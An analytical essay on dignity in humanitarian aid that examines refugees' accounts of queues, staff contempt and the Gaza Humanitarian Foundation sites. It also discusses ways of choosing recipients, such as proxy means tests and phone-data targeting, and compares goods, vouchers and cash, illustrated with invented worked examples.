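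The interviewers may also account for some of the contrast. In Bangladesh, a Bangladeshi team did 56 of the 75 individual interviews, and two Rohingya researchers did the other 19, all in Nayapara. Miles and colleagues later showed that Rohingya speak more favourably about aid when a Bangladeshi is asking. The difference between the camps fits this pattern. Rough treatment in aid queues, or theft of aid by volunteers, came up in 13 of 19 interviews in Nayapara, but in 12 of 41 in Kutupalong and 3 of 8 in Moynarghona, where Bangladeshis asked the questions. Conditions in Nayapara may really have been worse, because it was further from the agencies' base and people there reported having to pay bribes for food. Because the two teams worked in different places, nobody can separate the two explanations.

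Holloway and Fan judged that the choice of team had not significantly affected the data, since the findings were similar. That seems fair for the meaning of *ijjot*, because Rohingya people have little reason to hide from a Bangladeshi researcher that dignity involves family, faith and work. It is less convincing for their opinions of the aid or their praise of Bangladeshi hospitality. In Lebanon, by contrast, three of the seven researchers were Syrian.

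It is also unclear how much aid workers' and refugees' ideas of dignity differed in Bangladesh. Holloway and Fan write in one chapter that the ideas overlapped enough for most Rohingya to feel that agencies cared about their dignity, but in their conclusion they describe a disconnect. Aid workers there talked about listening to people and giving them choices, which is not far from respect. The evidence from Lebanon that understanding what people mean by dignity is not enough to make aid dignified is therefore stronger. The evidence from Bangladesh that agencies can do without that understanding is weaker, particularly as Rohingya women were still complaining about latrines shared with men.

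If relief at escaping Myanmar explains the favourable responses in 2018, responses should worsen as the memory fades and camp life becomes ordinary. The poor ratings that Miles and colleagues' Rohingya interviewers recorded in 2021 are consistent with that, but they concerned services rather than dignity. Rohingya interviewers might also have recorded similarly poor ratings in 2018.

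## Queues, crowds and the conduct of staff

In all six displacement crises that Mosel and Holloway compare, people said that queuing for aid was undignified. Recipients also complain about every other step of a distribution: hearing about it, getting there, proving who they are, taking what staff hand them and carrying it home.

### From the announcement to the walk home

Ground Truth Solutions' *Safety, dignity, and access must come first* (2022) gives one of the fullest accounts of the whole sequence. It draws on a survey of 922 people in the Central African Republic who had received cash or vouchers, and on longer interviews with 24 recipients in three towns. Most of the 24 knew when and where to come. Those who received their money by mobile phone liked being notified by text message because it was private and let them plan ahead. Syrians in Lebanon disliked texts from aid agencies, but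 those texts told them whether they would get aid at all, which is harder news to get by text than a time and a place.

People also have to travel to collect aid. A woman in Bambari described going long distances on an empty stomach, and women raising children alone worried about leaving them at home. In parts of Afghanistan, a woman can lose her reputation by making the trip. A displaced woman near Jalalabad told the Humanitarian Policy Group's researcher about a young widow who went to collect aid because the other adults in her family were out. She collected it from a community leader's house, where a large crowd had gathered, and people accused her of shaming the family. Her brother-in-law, who was supposed to marry her, refused, and it took more than four years to persuade him.

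Recipients complain most about waiting. Almost everyone interviewed in the Central African Republic reported delays, often because staff had called all the recipients at once. One man stood for six or seven hours in the sun or rain, and some people waited several days. South Sudanese refugees in Palorinya camp in Uganda said they lined up all day for food and sometimes did not get it until the next day. Displaced Colombians queued for up to 12 hours to register for cash and collect it.

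People without the right papers can have trouble when staff check their identity, even before any fingerprint or iris scan. In the Philippines, one man had fled the siege of Marawi and then a typhoon. Officials did not automatically give him the card that families use to claim aid, because he was not a registered voter in the town he had fled to. He persuaded them to give him one, but told the Humanitarian Policy Group's researcher that having to fight for what he was due was an affront to his dignity.

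The handover can embarrass people even when the goods are exactly what they asked for. In the 1990s, South Sudanese refugee women had no means of managing menstruation, and agencies responded with hygiene kits. They handed these out along with the food, in front of men and children. (Agencies often call them "dignity kits".)

Finally, recipients have to get their aid home. Some voucher recipients in the Central African Republic, especially those with large households, could not carry what they had bought. People who had just withdrawn mobile money were afraid of thieves. An elderly Rohingya man in Bangladesh sent his small grandson to carry heavy rations through the camp, and told Holloway and Fan's team that he would rather have had them delivered.

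### Time, exposure, danger and contempt

These complaints involve four harms: lost time, public exposure, physical danger and contempt from staff. The harms often occur together, but separating them is useful because a change that removes one may do nothing for the others.

Recipients take lost time personally because someone else decided that their day could be wasted. A man in Kaga Bandoro, in the Central African Republic, said people there considered the organisations' "chronic lateness" a lack of respect or carelessness. Yet 82% of the 922 people surveyed said that aid providers treated them with respect. These results need not conflict, since they come from different methods and slightly different months. Someone answering a survey question about respect probably thinks about whether the staff were polite, and has room to describe the six-hour wait in the sun only in a longer conversation.

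Waiting is harder to bear when other people can pay to avoid it. In Nayapara camp in Bangladesh, Rohingya refugees said that anyone with 20 to 50 taka (roughly 25 to 60 US cents) could take their ration first while the rest stayed in the sun.

Many of the displaced people from Marawi whose pride kept them from queuing had been wealthy traders, and being seen in line troubled them more than the wait. Most of them were staying with relatives, but government agencies usually gave out aid at evacuation centres, so they had to queue in public to collect it. "We are ashamed to line up," people told the interviewer. Poor local people whom the siege had not affected also joined the queues, and officials gave food to whoever was there, though the families who stayed away may have needed it more. Some Colombian women felt a similar shame when they queued for cash, because passers-by could see that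 they were in need. The Syrians who preferred cash partly because it spared them from queuing had evidently received it through a better-run system.

Rohingya women in aid queues also had to stand among unrelated men, which breaks purdah. Several single women said the aid queue was where they had felt least dignified since reaching Bangladesh.

Crowds can also be dangerous, particularly for older people, pregnant women and people with disabilities. Some of the violence in aid queues comes from the people running them. Rohingya refugees described staff and volunteers beating them with wooden or bamboo sticks while they stood in line. Displaced Afghans said distributors pushed or hit them, especially when the government was giving out the aid.

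Staff can show contempt without using violence. Afghans recalled distributors telling them "You do not know shame" and "You are always begging". A group of Rohingya women told Holloway and Fan's team that staff and volunteers asked whether they had come to rub up against the men in the queue, and called them sluts. The same workers served the men quickly and made the women wait. Young Rohingya men, whom Bangladesh did not allow to work, said workers asked them why they lived on aid instead of earning money. A 65-year-old woman felt belittled when aid workers addressed her as *tui*, the word for "you" that people use with young children.

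In Nayapara, where most interviewees reported rough treatment, people mainly blamed locally hired Bangladeshi staff. One man said these workers expected bribes when their supervisors were away. Refugees outnumbered local people two to one in the area, prices had risen and wages had fallen, and the workers were handing out things that their own neighbours needed and weren't getting. This may explain some of the workers' contempt for the refugees.

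Rohingya interviewees had much more praise for the Bangladeshi army. A young man in Kutupalong camp wished that soldiers would attend every distribution, because aid was handed out fairly when they were there. A woman there said that some NGO staff took the best items for themselves, but not when the army was watching. Interviewees may have exaggerated their praise out of courtesy to the Bangladeshi interviewers, but it is quite specific, and Holloway and Fan cite similar reports by other agencies. It suggests that refugees wanted somebody with the authority to stop the theft.

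### How much is scarcity and how much is design

Agencies can fairly say they have too few staff and too little food. How much of the indignity would remain if they organised the day differently with the same staff and food?

Appointments can shorten waits without adding to staff hours. Suppose, as a rough illustration with invented figures, that 3,000 people are due to collect a ration and the desks serve 10 people a minute, so serving everyone takes 300 minutes. If everyone arrives at opening, waits range from almost nothing to 300 minutes, with a mean of 150 minutes. If staff instead give people appointments in ten half-hour slots of 300 people each, the desks clear each group just as the next arrives, and the mean wait falls to 15 minutes.

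If N people arrive together and the desks serve r people a minute, the mean wait is N/(2r) minutes. Splitting them into k equal groups with separate arrival slots divides the wait by k, while doubling the number of desks only halves it.

| Arrangement | Mean wait | Longest wait | Largest crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone comes at opening | 150 minutes | 300 minutes | 3,000 |
| Everyone comes at opening, twice as many desks | 75 minutes | 150 minutes | 3,000 |
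| Ten half-hour slots | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 300 |
| Ten half-hour slots, but staff start an hour late | 75 minutes | 90 minutes | 900 |

In this example, calling everyone at once accounts for 135 of the 150 minutes, and the limited number of desks for only 15. Smaller crowds should also reduce the danger and, to some extent, the exposure. The man who complained about chronic lateness was right to single it out, because it easily spoils the gain. In the last row, a one-hour delay at the start carries over from slot to slot all day, so everybody waits an extra hour.

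Appointments are harder to run at real distributions, where people walk for hours, some have no clock, and names go missing from lists. More seriously, appointments work only if people trust that their ration will still be there. If the store holds 2,000 rations for 3,000 people, anyone with an afternoon slot has good reason to turn up at dawn, and a crowd forms again. Appointments can therefore fail when food is short, even if they work well when only staff are short.

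Preventing the other injuries takes varying amounts of money. Staff can stop calling women sluts without a larger budget, though supervising them takes some effort. Giving out hygiene kits away from the food line takes another table and a few women to run it. Delivering rations to people's homes is expensive, because someone must carry each one there. Appointments would not have helped the proudest families from Marawi very much, since they would still have had to queue, even if only for 15 minutes.

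### Separate lines, home delivery and appointments

Agencies have tried some of these changes, but have seldom measured what recipients thought of them.

In response to the South Sudanese women's complaint, agencies had women give out the hygiene kits separately, and recipients accepted this as more dignified, according to the Humanitarian Policy Group's case study. This account is one researcher's summary, written decades later, and it gives no figures.

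There is slightly more evidence for separate lines for men and women. In the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Dignity and ‘localisation’*, Holloway describes how the Bangladeshi team that had done many of the Rohingya interviews applied the findings to its own distributions. The team set up one line for men and one for women, and served the women first so that they could go home quickly. It said this was the easiest distribution it had run in the camps, and promised to keep the arrangement. This is the staff's view. The only evidence from recipients is a few remarks by Rohingya women who had used separate lines elsewhere. One said the agencies were clearly thinking about the problems women face on distribution days. Another was glad that women volunteers staffed the women's queue.

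The best evidence for home delivery comes from a discussion group of elderly Rohingya. Most had received aid at home, and all agreed that it upheld their dignity. A single mother in her thirties, who did not get home delivery herself, cited it as proof that agencies cared about old people's dignity. People in Lebanon and the Philippines also suggested home delivery, though they had not tried it. It might be less private than they hoped. In the Central African Republic, neighbours often found out who was receiving aid even when the agency had told recipients in private, and neighbours can easily see a worker carrying a sack to one door and not the next.

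Appointments should shorten queues by spreading out arrivals, but they have the weakest evidence. The Humanitarian Policy Group's study of South Sudanese refugees recommends trying appointment blocks for registration but reports no results from them. Recipients in the Central African Republic suggested serving different groups on different days, and people there said they felt safe when distributions alternated between groups and staff guided them through.

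None of these accounts compares people served the old way with similar people served the new way. An agency could do that quite cheaply by drawing lots to decide which distribution days use appointments, then having an outside interviewer ask people how staff treated them. The agency would learn whether a shorter wait makes people feel more respected or just less tired.

### The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation sites

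In Gaza in 2025, people seeking food faced long waits, exposure and gunfire in the same place.

Israel had kept food and other supplies out of Gaza for nearly three months. In late May, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organisation backed by Israel and the United States, began giving out food in place of the UN-coordinated system. According to The Times of Israel's *Waiting for Gaza City residents to head south*, Israel argued that Hamas was diverting aid under the old system and selling it to pay for fighters. The UN and other aid groups refused to take part, saying the new arrangement put aid under Israeli control and would help Israel move the population south.

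Shehada Hijazi, 41, gave the Associated Press an account that TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster, republished. He woke at dawn and walked 7 kilometres to a site in the far south. People shoved each other for hours outside a barbed-wire fence. When the site opened, they charged at hundreds of boxes stacked on pallets. Israeli soldiers opened fire, and a bullet hit his 23-year-old cousin in the foot. The two fled without any food. "This farce and humiliation are by design," Hijazi said. He planned to go back that Sunday because he had about 200 relatives to help feed.

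Other people described the first distribution at Rafah to TRT World's reporters. The broadcaster is openly hostile to Israel, so its commentary deserves caution, but the testimony resembles Hijazi's. Amina Al-Sallout, who had come with her child, fainted in a fenced lane that she compared to a metal oven. She called the day "a ritual of public humiliation for famine victims". Khaled Hajjaj walked more than 10 kilometres and went home with nothing. He said there were no lists, so some people got two boxes and others none, and that the American staff seemed to be learning on the job. He said it felt as if they were studying people "like lab rats". Another man said the UN agency for Palestinian refugees had not been perfect, but had kept order and never humiliated people like this.

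The UN human rights office counted at least 1,760 Palestinians killed while seeking aid between 27 May and 13 August, according to TRT World's *Controversial US-backed GHF, dubbed a 'death trap', winds down Gaza operations*. Of these, 994 died near the Foundation's sites and 766 along the routes of supply convoys.

Israel's military said that its soldiers had opened fire on Palestinians who approached them, and acknowledged firing warning shots at crowds. It disputed the death figures from Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry. While the sites were still running, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, told The Times of Israel that the army had learned "a lot of lessons" and changed how it arranged the sites and the forces around them. He said two new sites would be much closer to people. From the edge of the zone where Israel had told civilians to go, one would be a 5 to 10 minute walk and the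 other at most 20 minutes. If he was right, accounts from the first days may not describe the later ones. But it would also mean that the organisers could fix the long walks and confused foot traffic, as recipients had roughly been saying.

Scarcity explains part of what happened. Hungry people also stormed a UN warehouse in the week Hijazi made his journey, and more than two-fifths of the deaths in the UN count occurred along convoy routes. UN workers said that crowds almost stopped breaking into warehouses when enough aid was coming in.

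The design of the sites made things worse. Hindustan Times' *Privatised aid failed people of Gaza*, a comment article by a legal researcher, notes that four sites replaced more than 400. For about two million people, that is 500,000 per site instead of 5,000. Sites sometimes opened with only minutes' notice and might close soon afterwards, so it made sense to arrive early, wait close to the fence and run. The UN's network had often used coupons to tell families when to collect food, and such scenes were rare at its distribution points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the UN had run much of that network when more food was getting in, but it still shows that agencies in Gaza knew how to spread people out. Hunger and bad layout don't account for the shooting, since soldiers had to decide to fire.

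The Foundation suspended its work when a ceasefire began on 10 October 2025, and announced on 24 November that it was closing. It said it had delivered 187 million meals, which is less than one a day for each person in Gaza, according to Dawn's *Disputed Gaza aid distributor, backed by US and Israel, ends operations*. Its director, John Acree, said it had shown "there's a better way to deliver aid to Gaza" and that a US-led coordination centre in Israel would adopt and expand the model. The US State Department thanked the Foundation, while Hamas called for its prosecution. The Foundation had earlier asked UN agencies to use its sites, without success. According to *Gaza* (2026), a statement by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, in June 2026 the charity's staff were still treating many people injured in the violence.

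## Choosing who receives aid

People who went to the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation's first distribution said there were no lists, so food went to whoever reached it first. Most aid operations try to avoid this by deciding in advance who will receive aid, but their choices can still seem arbitrary to the people they turn away. Many Syrians in Lebanon told Grandi and colleagues that getting aid was a matter of luck, and some believed the UN had picked names at random. In fact, aid agencies there had built a selection formula from household data collected between 2014 and 2016.

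### Categories, community lists and formulas

The simplest method is to choose categories of people, such as widows, orphans or disabled people. Staff can apply categories quickly and most people understand them, but they are crude. A widow with working sons may qualify while a married labourer who can't feed six children does not. Some categories reflect what people used to own more than what they need now. Mosel and Holloway report that after the siege of Marawi in the Philippines, families who had rented their homes could not get housing support because they had not owned property.

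Agencies can instead ask local people to draw up or check the list of recipients. Members of a village committee know whose harvest failed and whose husband left, but they may favor their relatives and friends. Displaced Afghans accused the *maliks*, community leaders who often distribute aid, of corruption. A Syrian in Tripoli said that local NGOs helped only people who knew someone inside.

The proxy means test selects households using statistics instead of local knowledge. Poor households can seldom prove their income, because day labourers receive no payslips, so the test estimates it from facts that an interviewer can see or check, such as household size or whether the family owns a car. Statisticians first survey a sample of households in detail, recording these facts and what each household spends. They calculate how much each fact tends to raise or lower spending, and use those amounts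 as weights. Staff can then score any household from a short form, and those below a cutoff get aid.

Two invented families, the Karims and the Daouds, rent neighbouring rooms. The programme is for people who live on less than $48 a month each. Mr Karim has lost his job and owns a van that no longer runs. The Daouds have no vehicle, but a daughter abroad sends them money, and the form has no question about that.

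| | Weight | Karims | Daouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 60 | 60 |
| People in the household | −4 each | 5 people: −20 | 6 people: −24 |
| Head finished secondary school | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Owns a vehicle | +9 | +9 | 0 |
| **Score (estimated monthly spending per person)** | | **$55** | **$42** |
| Actual monthly spending per person | | $36 | $58 |
| Result with a cutoff of $48 | | Refused | Accepted |

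The poorer family gets nothing. The weight for vehicles may be right on average, since most families with a van are better off than most families without one, but it is wrong for the Karims, whose van is broken. If the interviewer had left out the van, they would have scored 46 and received aid.

An exclusion error is refusing a household the programme should reach, and an inclusion error is accepting one it should not. Suppose 40 of 100 households are poor and the agency can help 40. If the formula picks 28 poor households and 12 better-off ones, it misses 12 of the 40 poor households, an exclusion error of 30%. The inclusion error is also 30%, because 12 of the 40 recipients are better off. If the budget is then halved, the agency lowers the cutoff and helps 20 households, 16 of them poor. The inclusion error falls to 20%, which would look like progress in a report to a donor, but the exclusion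 error doubles to 60%.

A shortage of money had the same effect in Lebanon, where 17% of displaced Syrians received UNHCR's cash in 2017. Mosel and Holloway count as eligible the more than three-quarters of households that lived on less than $3.84 per person a day. Grandi and colleagues use a stricter definition, a survival minimum of $435 a month for a household of five (about $2.90 per person a day), and nearly 70% of registered refugees fell below it. Under the stricter definition, between 63% and 76% of eligible people would have received no cash even if every payment had gone to an eligible family. A better formula for choosing recipients could have changed which families missed out, but not how many. The range is wide because it is unclear whether the 17% refers to the 976,000 registered refugees or to all of the estimated 1.5 million Syrians in the country.

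### Luck, floor mats and neighbours

Refused families don't see the aid budget, so they compare themselves with neighbours who receive aid. A woman in Bar Elias, in the Bekaa Valley, said that families better off than hers were receiving aid, and that this felt like discrimination. A mother in Shatila, in Beirut, got nothing for her young child while women whose husbands could work got help. A man in Tripoli at first decided not to register with UNHCR, so that the aid would go to people who really needed it. When friends told him that far better-off people were receiving aid, he thought he might as well register too. Inclusion errors, or even rumours of them, can lead more people to ask for aid.

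Some of the errors that neighbours notice may not be errors. The Karims would know about the Daouds' remittances only if the Daouds mentioned them, and the Daouds might well assume that a family with a van was rich. One woman in Beirut wanted agencies to check their decisions with landlords and neighbours. Those checks would reveal that the van was broken, but agencies might also hear a lot of gossip.

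Being refused without knowing why can be humiliating. Another man in Tripoli said that seeing some people get assistance and others not made him feel like a beggar. This makes sense if, like one in six of the Syrians interviewed, a person regards aid as a right, because people can claim a right and appeal if it is denied, but can only hope for aid that seems to depend on luck. Many Syrians also thought that agencies based their decisions on what staff saw during home visits. The formula had reduced the need for visits, so people were confused when they learned, sometimes by text message, that they had lost their aid without anyone having spoken to them.

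Surveys usually miss people who receive no aid, but 88% of the 1,251 people interviewed by telephone in the districts of Haiti affected by the August 2021 earthquake had received none. Only 14% knew how agencies decided who got aid, according to Ground Truth Solutions' *People at the centre?*. In longer interviews, people alleged corruption in the selection and complained that aid workers did not visit to "see the reality".

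People who object to how an agency chooses recipients may think that the rule is wrong, that the agency is hiding it, or that it sets neighbours against each other. Agencies need to know which objection people have, because explaining a rule helps only those who don't know it or the reason for it.

Rohingya refugees accepted that a family twice as large should get twice as much food. They did not understand why it should also get an extra floor mat or lantern, since every family had a shelter and needed these things. The agency may have reasoned that ten people need more sleeping space than five. If so, nobody seems to have explained this to the other families, who thought the rule was wrong.

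Displaced Colombians found it hard to understand why women or disabled people got priority for aid. Once someone had explained it clearly, they did not feel that being left out threatened their dignity. This is the most encouraging finding about selection in the six displacement crises, but it comes from one of the two smallest studies and concerns groups that most people are willing to put first. An explanation might be harder for Mr Karim to accept if he learned that a van he can't drive had pushed his family's score over the cutoff.

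In November 2026, Doreen Chasauka, a mother of four in Phalombe in southern Malawi, walked to the distribution point and found her name missing from the list, according to allAfrica's *As 2.6 Million Hungry Malawians Fight Drought and Aid Cuts*. The village committee that helps check recipients explained that the money had run out and that only the very worst-off households were on the list. Knowing the rule may have spared her from suspecting favouritism, but she was still hungry. To buy maize flour, she now sells wild beans, whose seeds are toxic until she has boiled them repeatedly.

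Tension between neighbours is harder to remove. Unequal distributions caused more friction among Rohingya refugees than between them and the agencies. Displaced Filipinos described jealousy between relatives. A UN worker in Lebanon admitted that the formula had created tensions among people who lived together and shared their money. The worker said refugees would rather have smaller payments for more people. When Grandi and colleagues took their first findings back to small groups of Syrians, 14 of the 20 participants said everyone should get the same, whatever their situation.

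That preference may be weaker than it looks. It is awkward to tell a group of other refugees that you deserve more than they do. The participants were also describing a dignified distribution in general, apparently without having to weigh wider coverage against smaller payments. Sharing UNHCR's cash among all displaced Syrians would have cut each payment to about a sixth of its size. Other Syrians wanted agencies to select recipients more carefully. They asked for a thorough study of who was most in need, or for a shared database that would let one agency help people the others had missed.

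### Why agencies keep the criteria secret

Aid workers in Lebanon disagreed about whether to tell refugees how recipients were chosen. Those who opposed this gave Grandi and colleagues several reasons.

The most common worry was fraud. One NGO worker said that refugees who keep hearing the same questions, such as what they ate in the past 24 hours, have learned what to answer. This is a real problem, but it arose while the criteria were secret. People work out the criteria from the questions, and those who have had the most interviews or know someone on the staff do so first. Publishing the criteria might make cheating much worse for some facts but not others. Few people can fake their age or a missing leg, but a family can hide its van in the next street. Secrecy also prevents honest corrections. If the Karims knew that vehicles counted against them, they could show the interviewer that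 theirs doesn't start.

Other workers said the criteria were too hard to explain, especially the cutoff between two families that look almost the same. The cutoff is hard to explain because a family living on $47 per person and a family living on $49 are about equally poor, and the agency refuses one of them only because the money ran out. Syrians did not readily accept lack of funds as a justification. A man whose mother and sister had lost their aid for that reason said, "But this is not our fault." An agency can still show a family the facts it has recorded about them and ask whether they are right, without explaining the statistics. This would correct the entry for the Karims' van, but it would not fix the missing question about the Daouds' remittances.

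The founder of a Syrian NGO thought explanations were useless because, however carefully staff explained, people called them liars and accused them of stealing the relief fund. This is believable, since people rarely trust an explanation from someone they take for a thief, and some young men in Tripoli did suspect NGOs of stealing most of the assistance. So publishing an agency's rule would work better if an outsider could confirm that the agency follows it. But secrecy gives people no reason to trust the agency either. Agencies in Lebanon carry out a large vulnerability survey every year and put the results online, but they had not shared them with refugees, and many Syrians assumed nobody had ever done such a study.

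In March 2022, Ground Truth Solutions held a workshop in Haiti with aid organisations and government representatives. The workshop's recommendations included asking communities to help define the selection criteria, displaying the criteria at distribution sites, and explaining them in markets, schools and churches and on the radio. The last of these seems more useful than displaying them at distribution sites, which mostly reaches people who are already receiving aid. Neither the Haitian nor the Lebanese study compares places where agencies published the criteria with places where they did not. The case for openness therefore rests on the Colombian interviews and on the weakness of the arguments against it.

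### Equal shares in Dzaleka

In September 2026, refugee leaders in Malawi had to decide with real money how much they would give up for equal shares, a question the Syrian groups did not have to answer.

Dzaleka, a refugee camp near Malawi's capital, was built for about 10,000 people and now holds more than 60,000. Malawi restricts refugees' right to work and since 2023 has made them live in the camp, according to AFP's *UN warns of 'life-threatening' food crisis in Malawi refugee camp* (2026). In early September, the World Food Programme (WFP) gave 60,000 people about $8 each for the month, when a food basket with the minimum of 2,100 calories a day cost around $28. Ndizeye Innocent, a Burundian refugee who lives in the camp, described for allAfrica what happened when WFP proposed helping only disabled people, orphans and older refugees instead.

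Leaders of the Burundian, Congolese, Rwandan and Horn of Africa communities all rejected the plan. They said the categories left out teenage mothers, widows, single mothers, unemployed young people and large households living on one small income. They also thought deciding who was "vulnerable enough" would divide the camp. One refugee told Innocent it was better to share the little WFP had among everyone.

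The September money, about $480,000, would have bought full rations for about 17,000 people and left 43,000 with nothing. Innocent doesn't mention how much WFP offered the selected groups, so this comparison assumes full rations for clarity.

| Money for one month | How WFP could use it | People who get aid | Amount each | Share of a $28 ration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480,000 (September) | Equal shares, as paid | 60,000 | $8 | 29% |
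| $480,000 (September) | Full rations | about 17,000 | $28 | 100% |
| $280,000 (November) | Selected households, as planned | 35,000 | $8 | 29% |
| $280,000 (November) | Equal shares | 65,000 | $4.31 | 15% |

WFP had a serious argument for selection. Eight dollars, if spent entirely on food, buys about 600 calories a day, which is too little to live on. An orphan with no other support would go hungry on an equal share but eat properly on a full ration. If nobody in the camp had any other income, all 60,000 people would slowly starve on equal shares, while the same money could keep 17,000 of them healthy.

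The leaders' position makes more sense if most people have some other source of food, and they seem to, although AFP describes the refugees as having no means of subsistence. WFP had been paying less than a full ration for years, and Innocent writes of small incomes, businesses, shop credit and people who share their payment with a relative who received none. A household that earns a little from occasional work may depend on $8 a person to get by. Equal shares also require no assessment, leave out no one in need by mistake and avoid envy between neighbours.

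But the leaders spoke for people with conflicting interests. Disabled people, orphans and older refugees stood to gain from WFP's plan, and it is unclear how much say they had in rejecting it. A compromise would not have cost the others much. If 5,000 people had no other support, for example, WFP could have given them full rations for $140,000 and still paid everyone else about $6.

WFP went ahead with selection in November. It planned to give $8 a month to 35,000 people out of more than 65,000 and nothing to the rest, according to allAfrica's *Funding Shortages Force WFP to Prioritise Food Assistance for Refugees in Malawi*. The total amount had fallen by about 42% since September, and those selected got no more than before. The best argument for selecting the most vulnerable refugees is that they can get a fuller ration, which did not happen here, although equal shares would have left them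 with even less. WFP's director in Malawi, Hyoung-Joon Lim, said, "No one should have to decide which hungry family eats and which goes without."

WFP says that $8 covers half of a person's food needs, which would put a full ration at $16 instead of $28. In its appeal, however, WFP asked for $7.2 million to provide full rations for the 35,000 people through April 2027, or about $34 per person a month over six months. Some of that may be running costs, but $8 looks closer to a quarter of a full ration than to half.

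WFP also says that it developed the categories in consultation with refugee representatives. The camp's leaders had firmly rejected a similar plan only two months earlier, so even if the representatives were consulted, they may not have agreed. The day before the November distribution, refugees allegedly threw stones at police patrolling the camp, and police arrested three men, according to Xinhua's *Aid funding crisis leaves Malawi refugees facing hunger* (2026). The leaders had warned of divisions among refugees, but the anger that Xinhua reports was directed at the authorities. Resentment between neighbours may have gone unreported, since the news seldom covers it.

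In other camps, WFP has both reduced rations and given them to fewer people. In Uganda, it has cut rations and now reaches 663,000 refugees, down from 1.6 million in early 2025, according to allAfrica's *Funding Shortfalls Push Uganda's Refugees Deeper Into Hunger*. In South Sudan, it has halved rations and limited them to a third of the refugees, allAfrica's *South Sudan's Refugees Escaped War and Other Dangers* reports. Agencies seem to share aid equally until the shares become too small to justify.

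### Poverty scores in Jordan and phone records in Togo

The best-known dispute about selection by algorithm concerns Jordan's own citizens. Takaful is a cash programme that the World Bank helps to finance. It began in 2019 and pays poor families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to *Technology and Human Rights* by CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, first screens out families who fail basic conditions. It then estimates the income and wealth of the rest from 57 indicators and ranks them from poorest to richest, according to Digital Watch's *Poverty targeting algorithms expose flawed World Bank cash transfer program in Jordan*. This is the same kind of test as the Karims', but with more questions. The indicators include household size and ownership of cars, livestock or businesses, according to Toh and Braunschweiger (2023),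 in *Jordan*. Middle East Eye's *Jordan* adds water consumption and the age of the family car.

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on interviews with applicants, recipients, officials and community activists. According to AP's *Rights group* (2023), it concludes that the formula excludes people who are hungry or struggling, including owners of modest businesses. A small shop counts as wealth even if it earns almost nothing. Human Rights Watch also objects to ranking itself, arguing in a passage quoted by The Intercept (2023) that a crude ranking "pits one household against another" and makes people feel that the programme is unfair. The UN worker in Lebanon had said much the same about the refugee formula five years earlier.

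According to Human Rights Watch, the World Bank acknowledges that programmes aimed at the poor are prone to error and corruption but claims that the technologies it finances make selection more accurate, reliable and efficient. Neither the Bank nor the Jordanian government immediately answered AP's questions about the report. They were already revising the formula for release in July 2023, according to *Rights group*, Value the Markets' copy of the AP story.

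Human Rights Watch's interviews can show that the formula excludes people in need, but not how often, or whether another method would exclude fewer. People also complain when other people choose who gets aid. Several Syrians trusted the large international agencies more than local NGOs, and one man said that in local organisations the aid was in the hands of the workers. A formula at least doesn't favour anyone's relatives, but an applicant can argue with a village committee, and its members may already know that the van is broken.

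Human Rights Watch's *Jordan* (2023) calls for a move towards universal social protection, meaning support that doesn't depend on a poverty score. The leaders in Dzaleka wanted something similar, but WFP has a fixed sum and can't recover any of it, whereas a government can raise taxes to pay for universal support and get back some of what it gives richer citizens.

Machine learning extends the proxy means test by having a computer find the weights, often from data collected for other purposes. In Togo, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government and the charity GiveDirectly used satellite images to find the poorest areas and mobile phone records to choose people within them. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues estimated in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) that this method made 4–21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic methods the government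 had considered. It made 9–35% more than a full register of households would have, but Togo had no such register.

That gain is useful when an agency has to choose quickly and can't visit anyone. It doesn't relieve a shortage like the one in Lebanon, where most eligible families would have missed out under any formula. Using phone records also makes refusals harder to explain. The Karims can at least dispute an entry about a van, but a family refused because of its phone records would have nothing to correct, since it could learn only that it uses its phone like people who are better off.

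## Goods, vouchers and cash

Once an agency has chosen which families to help, it has to decide how many decisions to leave to them. If it hands out rice, it chooses what they will eat, and usually where and when they collect it. Vouchers leave more of these decisions to the family, and cash leaves nearly all of them.

| Form of aid | What to get | Where | When | Who can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
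| Food ration | The agency chooses | The distribution point | The distribution day | Everyone in the queue |
| Electronic food voucher | The recipient chooses from permitted foods | Contracted shops | Before the balance expires | The shopkeeper and other customers |
| Cash sent to a phone or bank card | The recipient chooses | Anywhere | Any time | Often only the recipient |

These are typical arrangements, and staff can make any of them better or worse. They can bring a ration to someone's door, or hand out cash at a desk in public. Mosel and Holloway compared six displacement crises and found that people considered cash more dignified only if staff delivered it in a dignified way.

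When an agency chooses goods for thousands of people, it can give many of them things they cannot use. In early September 2025, one agency gave new clothes to refugee households in Rwamwanja, a settlement of about 104,000 people in south-western Uganda. *Clothes don't fill empty stomachs* (Gumisiriza and Sabiti, 2025) reports that men received women's skirts and people without babies received baby clothes. An elderly woman stood in tears holding a pair of trousers, which she had never worn. Traders waited at the gate and set the prices, often as little as 1% of what the agency had paid. Families sold the clothes because they needed food, medicine or schoolbooks. Agency officials reportedly phoned refugee leaders afterwards and asked them to stop the sales.

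Sabiti, a refugee in Rwamwanja, took part in the distribution. She and Gumisiriza work with Cohere, an organisation that wants refugees to control more of the money, and they don't explain where the 1% comes from. People complained about more than waste. They had queued since dawn for clothes that nobody had chosen with them in mind, and some concluded that the agency had bought the cheapest clothes it could find and kept the rest of the money. Others suggested that an agency set on giving clothes could bring sellers to the site and let families choose.

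### Selling food to buy soap

Recipients also sell food they like, because they need things the agency doesn't provide. Many Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh did this. In *Food Aid, Trade and Welfare*, Carli, Endara and colleagues (2026) used a 2019 household survey to work out what the refugees were selling. At the time, WFP was replacing a fixed ration of rice, lentils and oil with an electronic voucher for 19 foods at its own stores. Each camp switched when its store was ready, so Carli and colleagues could compare 1,401 households in camps that mostly received rations with 780 in camps that mostly used vouchers.

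Ration households received 2.2 kg of lentils per person a month and ate about half. In the previous month, 57% had sold some for cash. Voucher households took only 0.6 kg of lentils and ate them all. They took extra rice instead, and about a third of them sold some of it. They got roughly 28 taka a kilo, compared with the 31 that WFP's stores charged. The sales gave them money for soap and transport, which the voucher did not cover. Both groups ate about the same number of calories, but voucher households spent about 50% more on things other than food.

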